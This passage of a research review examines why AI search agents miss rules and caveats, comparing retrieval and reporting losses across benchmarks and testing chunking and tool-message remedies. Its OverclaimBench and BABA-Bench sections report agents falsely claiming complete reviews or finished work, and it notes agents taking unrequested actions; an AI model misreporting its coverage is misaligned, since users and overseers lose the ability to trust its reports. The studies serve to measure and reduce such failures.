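More freedom to search helped with sentencing. The browsing agent got the exact level about twice as often as single-pass RAG, although its errors were slightly larger on average. The multi-agent approach might have scored higher if a content filter hadn't stopped it in 35 of the 200 cases.

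The methods found between 27% and 37% of the correct codes, so strict scoring isn't the main reason the coding scores are low. It does lower them, because a case has almost 13 codes on average and a single mistake makes the whole case count as wrong. A model that got each of 13 codes right 90% of the time, independently, would get the whole set right only about a quarter of the time. The prompts for both RAG methods also told the model to leave out a code rather than guess, which probably made it miss some correct ones.

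Soni and colleagues then looked at 50 of the browsing agent's failed runs and classified each by its first visible error:

| First visible error | Coding (25 runs) | Sentencing (25 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Lost consistency, usually after starting from the wrong term or guideline | 22 | 16 |
| Stopped before finishing the procedure | 3 | 4 |
| Missed a required element, such as a mandatory reduction | 0 | 5 |

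Missing a required element is the closest of these errors to missing an exception, but the five cases are a minimum because a run that started from the wrong guideline is counted in the first row even if the agent also missed an exception later. Soni and colleagues say they didn't try to separate retrieval from reasoning, and they didn't test the model with the relevant rules supplied. Their results show that current search methods don't make GPT-5 reliable at following a long manual, but they don't show whether it failed to find the rules or failed to apply them.

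### How much of the failure is retrieval loss

The results from the invented bank allow a rough estimate. If a model passes a share $r$ of the tasks when it searches and a share $g$ when it has the required documents, then supplying the documents removes this share of its failures:

$$\frac{g-r}{1-r}$$

Claude Opus 4.5 failed about 75 out of 100 tasks when it searched with a terminal, and about 60 when its prompt contained every required document. Providing the documents therefore reduced its failures by $(0.397 - 0.247)/(1 - 0.247)$, or 20%. The reduction was 10% for GPT-5.2 and 21% for Gemini 3 Pro, the lowest and highest of the five models in the table. Most of the failures would therefore have remained even if the agents had found every document they needed.

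Retrieval losses were still common, since the same five models surfaced only 46% to 62% of the required text with a terminal. In many tasks, the agent probably missed a document that it would have misapplied anyway, so the task would fail with or without the document. The estimate could also be too high, because supplying only the required documents removes the irrelevant ones, which makes the rules easier to apply.

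The airline results suggest a larger share. Across all six designs, about a third of failed checks came from rules missing from the agent's files, a third from facts the agent never got from the customer, and a third from wrong outcomes when the agent had both. Missing rules accounted for nearly half of the failures when agents searched an index of the original documents. In the two smaller test settings, where the builders could read everything, most failures were wrong outcomes even though the agent had the rule on file. But the agent didn't necessarily read every rule it had on file, so some of these were retrieval losses too.

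Many of the remaining failures don't involve exceptions. Shi and colleagues used language models to sort the failed runs at the bank. The largest type they describe, about 23%, combines inefficient searching with assumptions the agent should have checked with the customer. Another 14.5% came from products and policies that affect each other, 5% from doing things in the wrong order and 4% from believing customers' claims without checking them. Sierra adds that many models carry out the right actions and then do something nobody asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute along with an order for a new card.

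Supplying the rules fixed between a tenth and a fifth of the failures at the bank. Up to about half of the failed checks at the airline involved a rule the agent didn't have. Most of these agents probably failed more often by misapplying a rule they could already see than by lacking one, but the exact split depends on which documents they opened, and a check of the final records can't show that.

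## What agents open, what they miss and what they disclose

Two studies logged the text that agents opened and compared it with what the agents reported. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* asked agents to review sets of files with planted defects, and Zhang and colleagues asked them to find every matching document in a large collection. Neither study scored whether agents caught caveats, but in both, an agent can miss something important because it never opened the text, and the logs show when that happened.

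### File reviews with planted defects

The first study's test, OverclaimBench, consists of five jobs that people might give to a coding agent. In each, the agent had to review a folder of files, write a one-page brief and say how it had scoped the review.

| Job | Files | Tokens | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit the security of a billing service | 100 | 17,381 | Four, including full card numbers that the service stores and returns |
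| Review a cloud infrastructure setup | 100 | 53,616 | One, a fraud alarm with its response switched off |
| Decide whether to release a payments service | 221 | 99,792 | Four, including a permission check that covers only the first account in a batch |
| Sign off a set of mathematical proofs | 240 | 380,878 | Three incorrect proof steps |
| Plan two weeks of work for a software team | 519 | 133,374 | Three, including a backup job that reports success while failing |

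Some of these defects work like caveats. The infrastructure files define an alarm that should trigger a response when fraud checks pile up, but one setting turns that response off. An agent that reads the definition but not the setting will conclude that the alarm works, as if it had read a rule without its exception.

The researchers tested eight proprietary models, each in its own company's harness, and four models with downloadable weights, all in Claude Code. Each model did every job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs that involved code, leaving 1,140 runs. The proprietary models could have read everything, because even the proofs filled only 76% of the smallest context window among them.

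A program computed coverage from the log of each run. It listed the lines that appeared in only one file. A file counted as touched if a tool returned at least one of those lines to the agent, so a single grep match was enough. The program also measured the share of these lines that tools returned to the agent. Text that a sub-agent (a second agent that the first one starts and instructs) read counted too.

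The researchers set a stricter rule for the defects. Before any runs, they recorded every line needed to recognise each defect, and they counted the evidence as surfaced only if all of those lines reached the agent. They also checked that a model given only the relevant files could recognise each defect. The model had to report the defect, but stay silent once the researchers had repaired it or if any necessary file was missing.

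In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. Claude Fable 5 did best, touching every file in 47 of its 100 runs. Grok-4.6 and GPT-5.6-terra each did so in 18 runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in none of its 40. Agents also didn't always read all of the files they touched. Only 19.3% of runs surfaced every line the program tracked, and 17.8% of the runs that touched every file surfaced fewer than half of those lines.

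### How many missed defects were retrieval losses

Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had surfaced its evidence and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't. They did not report the other 16.8% of defects whose evidence they had surfaced.

Runs that touched every file still missed 32.4% of the defects. This figure is higher than 16.8% partly because some of these runs skipped most of the lines in the files they touched, so it doesn't measure the loss rate under full reading.

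The published counts make it possible to estimate how the misses divide. Across all runs, agents had 3,420 chances to report a defect and took 1,718 of them, or 50.2%. If $x$ is the share of defects whose evidence they surfaced, then

$$0.832x + 0.018(1-x) = 0.502$$

which gives $x \approx 0.595$. Agents therefore surfaced the evidence for about 60% of the defects. Of the roughly 1,700 misses, about 1,360 were retrieval losses and 340 were reporting losses, a split of four to one. Retrieval loss includes cases where the agent saw some of the necessary lines but not all of them.

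This looks very different from the invented bank, where supplying every required document removed only 10 to 21% of the failures. But even with the right rule, a bank agent had to carry out a long series of actions without a mistake. Here the agent only had to notice a problem and write it down, which is more like mentioning a caveat in an answer.

Agents sometimes read a defective file but did not report the defect. In one security audit, GPT-5.6-terra read all four defective files in full. It reported the card numbers and some unprotected bank details, but not the password-reset links kept in a log or the statement download links that never expire. In one release check, Claude Opus 5 also read all four defective files but reported only two of the defects.

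To study one way this can happen, the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof and asked for the usual sign-off. When the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step with the condition that the standard argument needs instead of the weaker one in the file. It also said that every step was justified, although the faulty step was the only one without a justification. The researchers suggest, as an interpretation, that the model recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the text. If they are right, a model that knows the usual dose of a drug might report that dose even after reading a label with a different dose for some patients.

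### What agents said about their own coverage

An agent that has opened 41 of 100 files should say so, because that limits every conclusion in its report. The incomplete reading counts as a caveat here, and the agent doesn't have to search for it.

When a run was incomplete, the agent usually didn't say so. Of the 774 incomplete runs, 52.8% ended with an explicit claim to have covered everything, and another 27.5% ended with no mention of the gap. The researchers call both kinds of ending misleading. Their combined share was 80.4%, ranging from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

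| Coverage and what the agent said about it | Runs | Defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, but claimed to be complete | 409 | 58.2% |
| Incomplete, with no mention of the gap | 213 | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, and said so | 152 | 76.8% |

Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, partly because many of these runs were proof reviews, where the defects were hardest to notice. An admission is useful because the user learns that someone needs to check the rest, but it isn't a sign of a better review.

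Overall, agents that had read less than a tenth of the text claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs but said it had read all of them in full. Claude Opus 5 said it had read all 221 files of the payments service, "not a sample", when it had opened 175. The only defect it missed was in one of the 46 files it skipped.

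Other statements were accurate but gave the wrong impression. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the same service, but it had never opened 85 of those modules, and compiling a file doesn't put its contents into the model's context. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 ended one proof review by saying that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line. It described the 113 unread proofs in one folder as "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

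Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the incomplete runs into these categories, using the agent's final report and the list of files it had touched. The researchers repeated each judgment eight times, and all eight agreed for 91.1% of the runs. A bigger concern is that the rates may not generalise. The researchers deliberately made the jobs demanding, because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and developed them mostly by trying them on Claude Opus.

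The researchers think training may reward reports that look complete, since a grader who sees only the final report can't tell whether the agent did the work, but they didn't test this. OpenAI had earlier tried to reduce such false claims by training a model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released later, were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

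*BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that handle cases on behalf of patients, found a similar pattern. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 71% ended because the agent declared the case finished while required work remained. Only 219 runs reached the action limit. The agents had nearly always started the work but stopped partway. Of the 717 final summaries that clearly claimed completion, 32% came from runs that had missed a required outcome. These figures don't measure how much text the agents left unread, though.

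### Searching collections too large to read at once

OverclaimBench's files fit into a context window, but most of the ten collections in MExAS, a test by Zhang and colleagues, are too large for one. The collections each contain 4,676 to 290,956 documents and cover fact-checking, programming, law and medicine. The agent might have to find every contract clause of a certain type, for instance, and usually about one document in twenty matches.

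The researchers tested GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Astra in Codex, and Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code. Opus's sub-agents ran on Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model. Each agent did each task on ten random halves of the collection, for 100 runs per agent.

The researchers measured exposure by listing the five-word sequences in each document that occurred in no other, then searching for them in the text that tools had returned. A document counted as "never shown" if none of its sequences appeared and as "mostly shown" if at least half did. They included text shown to sub-agents but excluded the model's own writing, so that mentioning a document didn't count as exposure to it.

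The models could recognise matching documents when they had few to look through. Given only 100 documents, half of which matched, all three agents found about 93% of the matches. The two GPT agents found a much smaller share as the collections grew. GPT-6.1-Sol found 80.0% of the matches when searching a tenth of each collection, 62.8% when searching half and 48.4% when searching all of it. GPT-6-Astra's share fell from 84.3% to 69.6% and then 53.1%, while Claude Opus 5.5's fell only from 84.2% to 81.9% and then 81.2%.

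Claude did better because it read more of the documents. The GPT agents looked at a small sample, wrote a program with rules for spotting matches, ran it over the whole collection and checked some of the results. Claude usually split the collection into batches and had sub-agents read them. Across its 100 runs, it showed a sub-agent most of the text of 79% of the documents.

The contradiction task described earlier has 290,956 pairs of a statement and a passage. GPT-6.1-Sol printed 295 pairs and wrote rules to detect negations and conflicting numbers, dates and actions. The model never saw about 99% of the pairs. It found 18% of the contradictions, and roughly three quarters of those were in pairs it had never seen. So a program can find relevant text the model hasn't read, but only if the text contains the cues its rules detect.

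GPT-6-Astra's rules failed in a similar way on another fact-checking task. The agent set aside claims whose words all appeared in the evidence. One claim had swapped two reviewers' ratings, but the agent never looked at it because both numbers were in the evidence. A search for warning words has a similar weakness, as the drug labels showed.

To find the contradictions, Claude split the pairs into 179 batches and had a sub-agent label every pair in each batch. It found 79.7% of the contradictions, but 45% of the pairs it returned weren't contradictions according to the answer key. It missed 2,359 contradictions, though a sub-agent had been shown at least half of the distinctive text for 2,345 of them. Reading nearly everything therefore removed almost all of the retrieval loss but left a reporting loss of about 20%.

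Claude, which had read the most, was also the most open about what it might have missed. In 72 of its 100 runs it said that its results might be incomplete, and in another 27 it mentioned some limitation of its method. In 184 of its 200 runs, GPT did not mention in its final message that its search was incomplete. In one of the other 16, it stated that "only 6,150 of 145,478 records were individually reviewed".

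### A qualification missing from the excerpts

In one of Claude's runs in MExAS, an agent missed an actual caveat. The task was to find every medical article that reported certain harmful reactions to a drug. Claude first used keywords to select articles. It then gave its sub-agents each article's title, a shortened abstract and up to seven sentences that matched the search term. The sub-agents were to open the full article only if these excerpts were ambiguous.

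One article described a patient with COVID-19 pneumonia and thrombocytopenia, a shortage of the blood cells that help clotting. Eighteen sentences matched the search, and the sub-agent received the first seven, which linked the condition to COVID-19. The doctors also noted that the patient had taken the antibiotic azithromycin and wrote that "we cannot exclude the possibility of drug-induced thrombocytopenia", but the excerpts didn't include that sentence. The sub-agent rated the article's chance of being a match at 0.15. Claude dropped the article because its cutoff was 0.4, and no model ever opened the full text.

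The sentence limits the article's main explanation, but it came too late in the text to be among the first seven matches. The sub-agent had no reason to think from the excerpts that anything was missing, so the instruction to open ambiguous articles didn't help. The caveat is weak, though, because the doctors added that azithromycin rarely causes this reaction. A reader with the whole article might also have rated the caveat low.

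In the same run, 196 of the 232 articles that Claude missed had passed the keyword search but received ratings below the cutoff. It is unknown how many of them a sub-agent would have rated higher after reading the full text.

### A cheaper model that read everything

Zhang and colleagues also tried the simplest alternative, having GPT-6-Luna, a cheaper and weaker model, read every document in half of each collection in batches of up to 20. This cost $29.07 for all ten tasks, compared with $317.17 for Claude Opus 5.5, $172.90 for GPT-6-Astra and $35.58 for GPT-6.1-Sol. Luna found 80.8% of the matching documents, about as many as Claude and more than either of the other GPT models.

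The table shows the percentage of matching documents found on six of the tasks and across all ten.

| What the agent had to find | Luna, reading everything | GPT-6.1-Sol, searching | GPT-6-Astra, searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements that a passage contradicts | 81.8 | 20.3 | 26.0 |
| Wrong descriptions of cited court rulings | 56.0 | 24.0 | 33.6 |
| Claims that Wikipedia evidence refutes | 83.6 | 55.3 | 60.0 |
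| Trials in which an outcome decreased | 94.4 | 78.0 | 86.2 |
| Contract clauses of a given type | 91.7 | 91.0 | 91.2 |
| Articles on a given drug reaction | 73.8 | 74.6 | 76.2 |
| All ten tasks | 80.8 | 62.8 | 69.6 |

Searching did worst on tasks such as finding contradictions, where no keyword identifies a match and a reader has to compare two pieces of text. It did as well as full reading on the contract clauses, where the collection was small enough for the agents to read much of it, and on drug reactions, which have names to search for. Searching therefore probably works better for caveats that have their own keyword than for those a reader can recognise only by comparing them with the user's situation.

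Only 43.5% of the documents Luna returned were correct, compared with about 65% for the two searching models, so part of its advantage may come from flagging documents more freely. Its F1 score was 54.5, while the three agents scored between 56.4 and 64.4. For caveats, a wrong document corresponds to a warning that doesn't apply. One such warning does little harm, but a user who gets twenty may stop reading warnings.

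The comparison has other limits. Luna ran once on one half of each collection, while the agents' figures are averages over ten. Luna's low price also explains much of its low cost, so the result doesn't show that reading is cheaper than searching with the same model. Some documents counted as wrong were right. When the researchers had another model check 1,000 of the three agents' false matches, it attributed 58.5% of them to errors in the answer key.

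### Would the agents have noticed what they skipped?

An agent can't report a defect it hasn't read, except by a lucky guess. The important number is how many of the unread defects it would have reported if it had read them. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects they did read, which suggests they would have reported most of the others too. But the defects they read weren't a random sample, so the rate for the unread ones could differ.

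The defects that agents didn't read may have been harder to notice. The proof review had the most text of the five jobs, so agents were more likely to skip parts of it, and its defects were also the least noticeable. Agents may also have been more careful in some runs, both reading more and thinking harder about what they read. If either is true, reading the skipped files would have helped less than the 83.2% figure suggests.

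The 91% figure given earlier from MExAS, for matching documents that agents had mostly been shown, has the same problem. The GPT agents tended to print documents that their rules had already picked out, and those were probably the easiest to recognise. The sub-agents that read nearly all of the contradictions found only 80% of them.

One experiment in OverclaimBench avoids part of this problem. The researchers told six of the models either to use sub-agents for substantial parts of the review or to do all the work themselves. The 1,200 runs used the same files and otherwise the same instructions.

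| Model | Lines surfaced, working alone → with sub-agents | Defects reported, working alone → with sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.6% → 82.6% | 27.7% → 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.3% → 98.9% | 69.7% → 95.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 67.3% → 97.6% | 54.7% → 75.7% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 67.6% → 86.8% | 44.7% → 58.7% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 56.4% → 72.2% | 41.3% → 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 65.7% → 86.0% | 61.7% → 82.7% |
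| All six | 67.0% → 87.3% | 49.9% → 69.6% |

With sub-agents, coverage and reported defects both rose for every model, and by similar amounts overall. The researchers decided which runs used sub-agents, so differences in carefulness between runs can't explain the result. This is the best evidence in either study that agents miss things because they don't read them.

The comparison with sub-agents still doesn't isolate the effect of reading more, because sub-agents change more than how much of the text is read. Each one works on a smaller part of the text with less in its context, which could make it better at noticing problems. With sub-agents, Claude Opus 5 surfaced only 11.6 percentage points more of the lines but reported 26 points more of the defects. Either the extra lines happened to contain many of the defects, or the sub-agents also noticed defects that Claude had overlooked when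 it worked alone.

With sub-agents, the agents read more and left fewer reviews incomplete, but the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. A main agent may have no record of what its sub-agents skipped. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Claude Opus 5, which the researchers cite, that the model can pass on sub-agents' claims without checking them.

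These results could understate or overstate how often agents miss caveats. Users in both studies asked for exactly what the agents missed, and an agent has even less reason to look for a warning that nobody asked about. On the other hand, many caveats are easier to find than these defects. OverclaimBench spreads the evidence for some defects over several files so that one keyword search won't reveal it. That is closer to a contract in which a company has buried an unfavourable term than to an ordinary manual. But nobody worded the defects to escape notice, so the test doesn't show how agents handle contract terms that are worded that way.

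### Conditions that agents never checked

An agent may check its answer against only some of the conditions a user states. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, call it illusory completion when an agent treats a question as settled although at least one condition is unresolved or contradicted by the evidence. They collected 215 questions, each with at least three separate conditions that the answer had to meet, from five existing tests.

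The model gpt-oss-120b kept a ledger of each run. For every candidate answer and every condition, it recorded whether the search results supported the condition, contradicted it or left it open. It also recorded whether the agent had accepted the condition, rejected it or never addressed it. An answer counted as underverified if any condition lacked support in the search results. Human checkers agreed with 93% of these verdicts.

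The ten agents tested without extra help gave underverified answers in 52.1% to 94.9% of runs, depending on the agent. Tongyi DeepResearch had the lowest rate and the highest share of correct answers, at 56.7%. In 19.1% of its runs, the answer was correct but underverified. Grading only the answers would hide this problem, as it would a missing caveat. The model may know from training that a condition holds, so an underverified answer isn't always careless.

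The ledger shows four ways this happens. In a bare assertion, the agent states, without any evidence from its searches, that a condition holds. In an overlooked refutation, a search result contradicts a condition and the agent doesn't react. In stagnation, the last three steps before the answer change nothing while a condition is still open. In a premature exit, the agent answers without addressing one of the conditions at all. The paper describes a run with several of these, in which the agent answers with the singer Drake although it has no evidence for one condition, has ignored a result that contradicts another and has never looked into a third.

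Overlooked refutation is like a reporting loss, because the evidence was in the model's context. The other three mostly involve evidence that the agent never found. One agent built on gpt-oss-120b failed to find evidence much more often than it ignored evidence. Premature exit occurred in 60% of its runs, stagnation in 56% and overlooked refutation in 10%, and a run could have more than one of these.

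Among three agents trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, the stronger ones made fewer bare assertions and premature exits but overlooked more refutations. An agent that searches more thoroughly finds more evidence against its answer, which it must then act on. If caveats follow the same pattern, agents that search better will find some caveats they would otherwise have missed but still fail to report them.

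These agents used open models, mostly from 2025, so current rates are probably lower. The conditions were also in the question, so the agent could have checked them one by one, which it can't do with a caveat it doesn't know about.

Other tests suggest that deciding when to stop is a separate weakness. The SeekBench figure given earlier, on agents that answered too soon, applies to agents trained with reinforcement learning. Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, built SeekBench from 190 runs that experts had annotated step by step. *DoGBench* cites a study called CaRT, which found that models may stop after a certain number of turns instead of checking for a decisive fact. Such a rule doesn't depend on how much of a document the agent has read.

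### Reports from real use

Evidence from deployed agents is thinner. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* cites an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 real sessions with coding agents. In 22.58% of the episodes where an agent acted against what the developer wanted, the problem was an inaccurate report of its own work. The paper also cites a study of coding assistant failures by Al Hasan and Biswas as evidence that agents claim actions they never took. OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the problems it has seen when people use GPT-5.6 for coding. These reports make it less likely that OverclaimBench's results come only from its artificial setup. But in all of them, it is unknown how much of the relevant text the agents had retrieved, so they can't show whether searching caused the false claims.

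In April 2026, Cloudflare, which provides security and delivery services for websites, launched a tool that checks how well a website works for AI agents, described in Jesus and Morrison's *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?* A file called llms.txt, which lists a site's pages, helps agents. But according to a summary of the article on sysdesign-wiki, a site that covers engineering articles, a single list of Cloudflare's more than 5,000 documentation pages would be too long for most agents' context windows. An agent then falls back on repeated keyword searches, a pattern known as a "grep loop", which is slower, more expensive and more likely to lose information than reading the whole file, according to the summary.

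Cloudflare therefore gave each section of its documentation its own shorter list, so that an agent can read the whole list, pick the right page and open it once. It tested this by having the model Kimi-k2.5 answer detailed technical questions using Cloudflare's documentation and that of other large sites. According to sysdesign-wiki, the agent used 31% fewer tokens on Cloudflare's documentation and reached the correct answer 66% faster.

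That is a real saving, but the published figures, which cover tokens and the time to a correct answer, don't show which passages the agent opened or whether its answers left out any warnings on those pages. The sites also differed in content, not just in how they listed their pages, and sysdesign-wiki notes that Cloudflare didn't disclose which sites it used for comparison.

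## Tests of ways to keep caveats in view

Suppose the preface of a 120-page manual for a battery backup unit warns readers not to open any panel for ten minutes after shutdown, because internal parts still hold a dangerous charge. On page 84, a section called "Replacing the air filter" tells the reader to switch off the unit, open the side panel and slide out the filter. A technician asks an agent how to replace the air filter. The agent searches for "air filter", opens page 84 and answers with those three steps. The search misses the warning because the preface doesn't mention filters.

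The manual is invented, but it shows how the usual remedies differ.

| Remedy | What the agent would get |
|---|---|
| Add a note about its context to each chunk | The steps and a note that they come from the maintenance chapter |
| Split the manual at its headings | The whole filter section, without the preface |
| Return the surrounding pages | More of the maintenance chapter, without the preface |
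| List the headings first | A heading such as "Safety information", which the agent may or may not open |
| Search again for warnings | The preface warning and every other warning in the manual |
| Read the whole manual | The preface warning, 83 pages before the steps |
| Repeat the warning at the step | The warning, in the first search result |

### Adding context to each chunk

Contextual retrieval, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, adds context to chunks that are unclear on their own. A model reads the whole document and writes a note of 50 to 100 tokens about where each chunk fits in, which software puts before the chunk prior to indexing. A chunk about "the company's revenue", for example, gets a note that names the company and the quarter. In Anthropic's tests, the share of relevant text missing from the top 20 results fell from 5.7% to 3.7% with embedding search, to 2.9% when BM25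 keyword search was added, and to 1.9% when reranking was added too. Anthropic put the one-time cost of generating the notes at $1.02 per million tokens of documents.

Later tests are less favourable. Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026), in *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, compared the method with simpler ones on 200 Wikipedia articles and 1,585 research papers. They scored how much of the evidence for each question the top ten results covered, with more credit for higher places. These are the scores on the papers, out of 1:

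| How the researchers prepared the chunks | Score |
|---|---|
| Fixed size | 0.098 |
| Fixed size, with a model-written note | 0.114 |
| Cut at section boundaries | 0.117 |
| Cut at section boundaries, with headings from other documents | 0.109 |
| Cut at section boundaries, with their own headings | 0.125 |

The notes helped, but cutting the text at section boundaries helped slightly more, even with nothing added. The mismatched headings, used as a placebo, lowered the score, so the gain from the right headings must come from their content and not just from the extra words. The notes also take up space, and when the retrieved text had to fit into 512 tokens, chunks with notes scored lower than plain ones on both collections.

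The benefit may also depend on whether the agent is searching many documents or just one. *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (2026) found that adding context to chunks generally improves searches across a collection, but according to Kuehlkamp and colleagues, it made searches within a single document worse. A technician's agent with one manual would be searching within a single document.

*CRAwLeR* comes closest to testing the method on caveats. It used Danish and Polish laws and filtered out questions that an ordinary search could handle. With model-written notes, the right passage was in the top ten for 55% of the Danish questions and 59% of the Polish ones. One failure involved a rule that the local council allocates vacant homes for elderly people, except in cases that another section covers. The question was about that exception. The note described the waiting list and the order of allocation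 but left out the exception, and both kinds of search missed the passage.

The model that wrote the notes mattered far more than the search method. When a smaller model from the same family wrote them, the Polish result fell from 59% to 42%, while a weaker embedding model made almost no difference. Contextual retrieval therefore moves part of the problem to the note-writing stage, where a model can leave out a caveat before anyone has asked a question.

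### Splitting by section and returning more text

Splitting a document at its headings keeps a rule and a nearby exception in the same chunk. More elaborate software that chooses the boundaries may not be worth the extra computing time. *Chunking Methods on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Śmigielski, Rajkowski and colleagues, 2026) compared eight splitting methods on eleven sets of documents. The best method that finished on every set put relevant text in the top five results 89.4% of the time, compared with 87.7% for fixed-size chunks. It took up to 12 minutes per set, while fixed-size splitting took less than a second. A method that uses a language model to choose the boundaries exceeded the 48-hour limit on seven of the sets.

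Better retrieval also doesn't always improve the answers. In *Breaking It Down*, Allamraju, Chitale and colleagues (2025) trained a splitter on the section boundaries of medical papers. Its retrieval score was about 0.3 out of 1. Ordinary splitters scored almost zero, so low that it suggests the test was unusually hard on them. But with one of the embedding models, answers based on the trained splitter's chunks had the same average word overlap with the reference answers as those based on fixed-size chunks.

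Narrowing a search to certain sections can make it worse. Kuehlkamp and colleagues tried having the software pick the five most promising sections and then rank the chunks in them first. This lowered the scores on both collections. On the research papers, the five sections included one with the evidence only 17 to 20% of the time. *When Retrieval Metrics Mislead* (2026) found the same problem with rules for customer service agents, where the search had to find the clause that governed a decision. Choosing a section first made the search worse because it often dropped the clause. The best method had the clause in its top ten results for 36% of airline decisions and 72% of retail ones. In the filter example, an agent that restricts its search to the maintenance chapter cannot find the preface.

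In *Three Sides of Retrieval*, Chong (2026) tested three additions to a RAG system for workplace rules and manuals. The first adds neighbouring chunks under the same heading. The second compares the question with the document's headings and loads whole pages from the best matches. The third checks a draft answer for gaps and searches again. Two models answered 24 questions with each combination, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the answers from 1 to 5 against reference answers.

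| Addition | Accuracy | Completeness | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.65 | 3.50 | 66 s |
| Neighbouring chunks | 3.75 | 3.58 | 76 s |
| Whole pages | 3.83 | 3.90 | 73 s |
| Gap check | 3.83 | 3.96 | 165 s |
| Whole pages and gap check | 4.00 | 4.10 | 171 s |
| All three | 3.98 | 3.96 | 154 s |

Including neighbouring chunks had no significant effect. Including whole pages made answers more complete and added little time, and Chong argues that whole pages keep rules together with their conditions and exceptions. But the scores count a caveat only if the reference answer includes it. The same system produced the reference answers with all its features switched on, which may favour those features, although people checked the answers against the documents.

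### Searching for exceptions on purpose

Chong's software would probably not open the preface, because its heading, "Safety information", has little in common with a question about filters. An agent that reads the list of headings itself could recognise that the preface might apply. None of these studies measured whether agents that read the headings keep more caveats.

The closest test of a deliberate search for exceptions is in *CA-RAG* (Kumar, Kshirsagar and Ryan, 2026), which describes a system that writes data-sharing agreements one section at a time. Before each search, the system looks up what the section must contain and which rules apply, and adds those terms to the query. For a section on transfers to third parties, for instance, it adds terms about transfer mechanisms and required privacy assessments. This changes the first search instead of adding a second one, but either way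 the software looks for obligations that the original query doesn't mention.

With six passages per search, the share of relevant passages found rose from 54.0% to 59.5%, and the share of retrieved passages that were relevant rose from 52.7% to 56.9%. The system found evidence for required clauses more often in healthcare, had little room to improve in education, and found less direct evidence than ordinary RAG did in finance. Kumar and colleagues also tried giving the model the requirements only when it wrote the agreement. The agreements then covered more of the required clauses but scored lower on overall compliance, so a list of required topics does not replace the source text.

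A search designed to find warnings can still miss them. *Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model System for Comprehensive Drug Contraindications* (2025) describes a system that checks whether a drug is unsafe for a patient. In a test on pairs of drugs that people shouldn't take together, it correctly flagged 29 pairs but called 21 safe after failing to retrieve the evidence. Calling a pair safe after a failed search is worse than not searching if the user assumes the check was completed.

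Chong's gap check is another kind of second search, but it compares the draft with the question. The three steps fully answer the technician's question, so the check might find no gap. Reranking has a similar limitation. The agent in *A New Role for Relevance* can rerank up to 500 grep matches by relevance to the question and the search terms, then show the model the top 30. With GPT-5.4-mini, this raised accuracy on 100 questions from 81% to 84%. But if the technician's agent searched for "panel", the same method could rank the preface warning below dozens of passages about filters.

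### Telling the agent what the search skipped

An agent that finds no warning may conclude that there isn't one, even if its tool searched only part of the text. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) tested whether a clearer message from the tool prevents this. The experiment used a research assistant for the Pilsudski Institute in New York. The assistant's agents search an archive of 17,807 documents. One of its tools searched a document for a term but read only the first million characters of each field. When it found nothing, it still printed "Searched the FULL text". In seven documents, at least one term appeared only after the cutoff, in one case 72 characters after it.

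Jeffries rewrote the message but kept the search result the same. In the new version, Jeffries gave the cutoff and the full length of the text, added that the term "may still occur in the UNSEARCHED remainder", and told the agent not to report it as absent. Jeffries also rewrote messages with three other faults. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered questions based on 40 tool results, five times with each wording, for 1,200 runs. Two models graded the answers, and a person decided the cases where their grades differed.

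Jeffries also tested verifiers, models that check an agent's answer against the tool's output. For each of the 40 results, Jeffries wrote a false answer and asked three verifiers whether the output supported it. The table shows the findings with the original and the rewritten messages. The figures for agents leave out eight cases that Jeffries used to adjust the grading.

| What the original message left out | Agents' answers with an unsupported claim | False answers that verifiers accepted |
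|---|---|---|
| Part of the text was not searched | 100% → 8% | 30 of 30 → 0 of 30 |
| More documents matched than the tool listed | 62% → 0% | 30 of 30 → 0 of 30 |
| A page number was an estimate | 100% → 20% | 30 of 30 → 0 of 30 |
| A number identified a document, not a scanned page | 100% → 94% | 18 of 30 → 14 of 30 |

For the first three faults, the rewritten messages turned all 90 acceptances into rejections. Clearer labels barely helped with the fourth fault, and Jeffries concludes that the software itself has to block the wrong kind of number.

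Verifiers also accepted most of the false answers that agents had actually written. With the original messages, they accepted 95% of the answers that overstated how much text the tool had searched. Jeffries then took 46 false answers about incomplete searches and cut-off lists, and varied what the verifiers knew and what they had to judge:

| Question to the verifier | Tool output only | With the missing facts |
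|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% accepted | 61% accepted |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% accepted | 0% accepted |

A second model therefore adds little protection if it reads the same misleading message as the first.

Instructions account for part of the effect on agents. The original message allowed the agent to tell the user that the term wasn't in the transcript, while the new one forbade it. Jeffries didn't test the added facts on their own. The agents also saw only one tool result and couldn't investigate further. Jeffries chose faults already known from one system, so the rates don't show how common such faults are.

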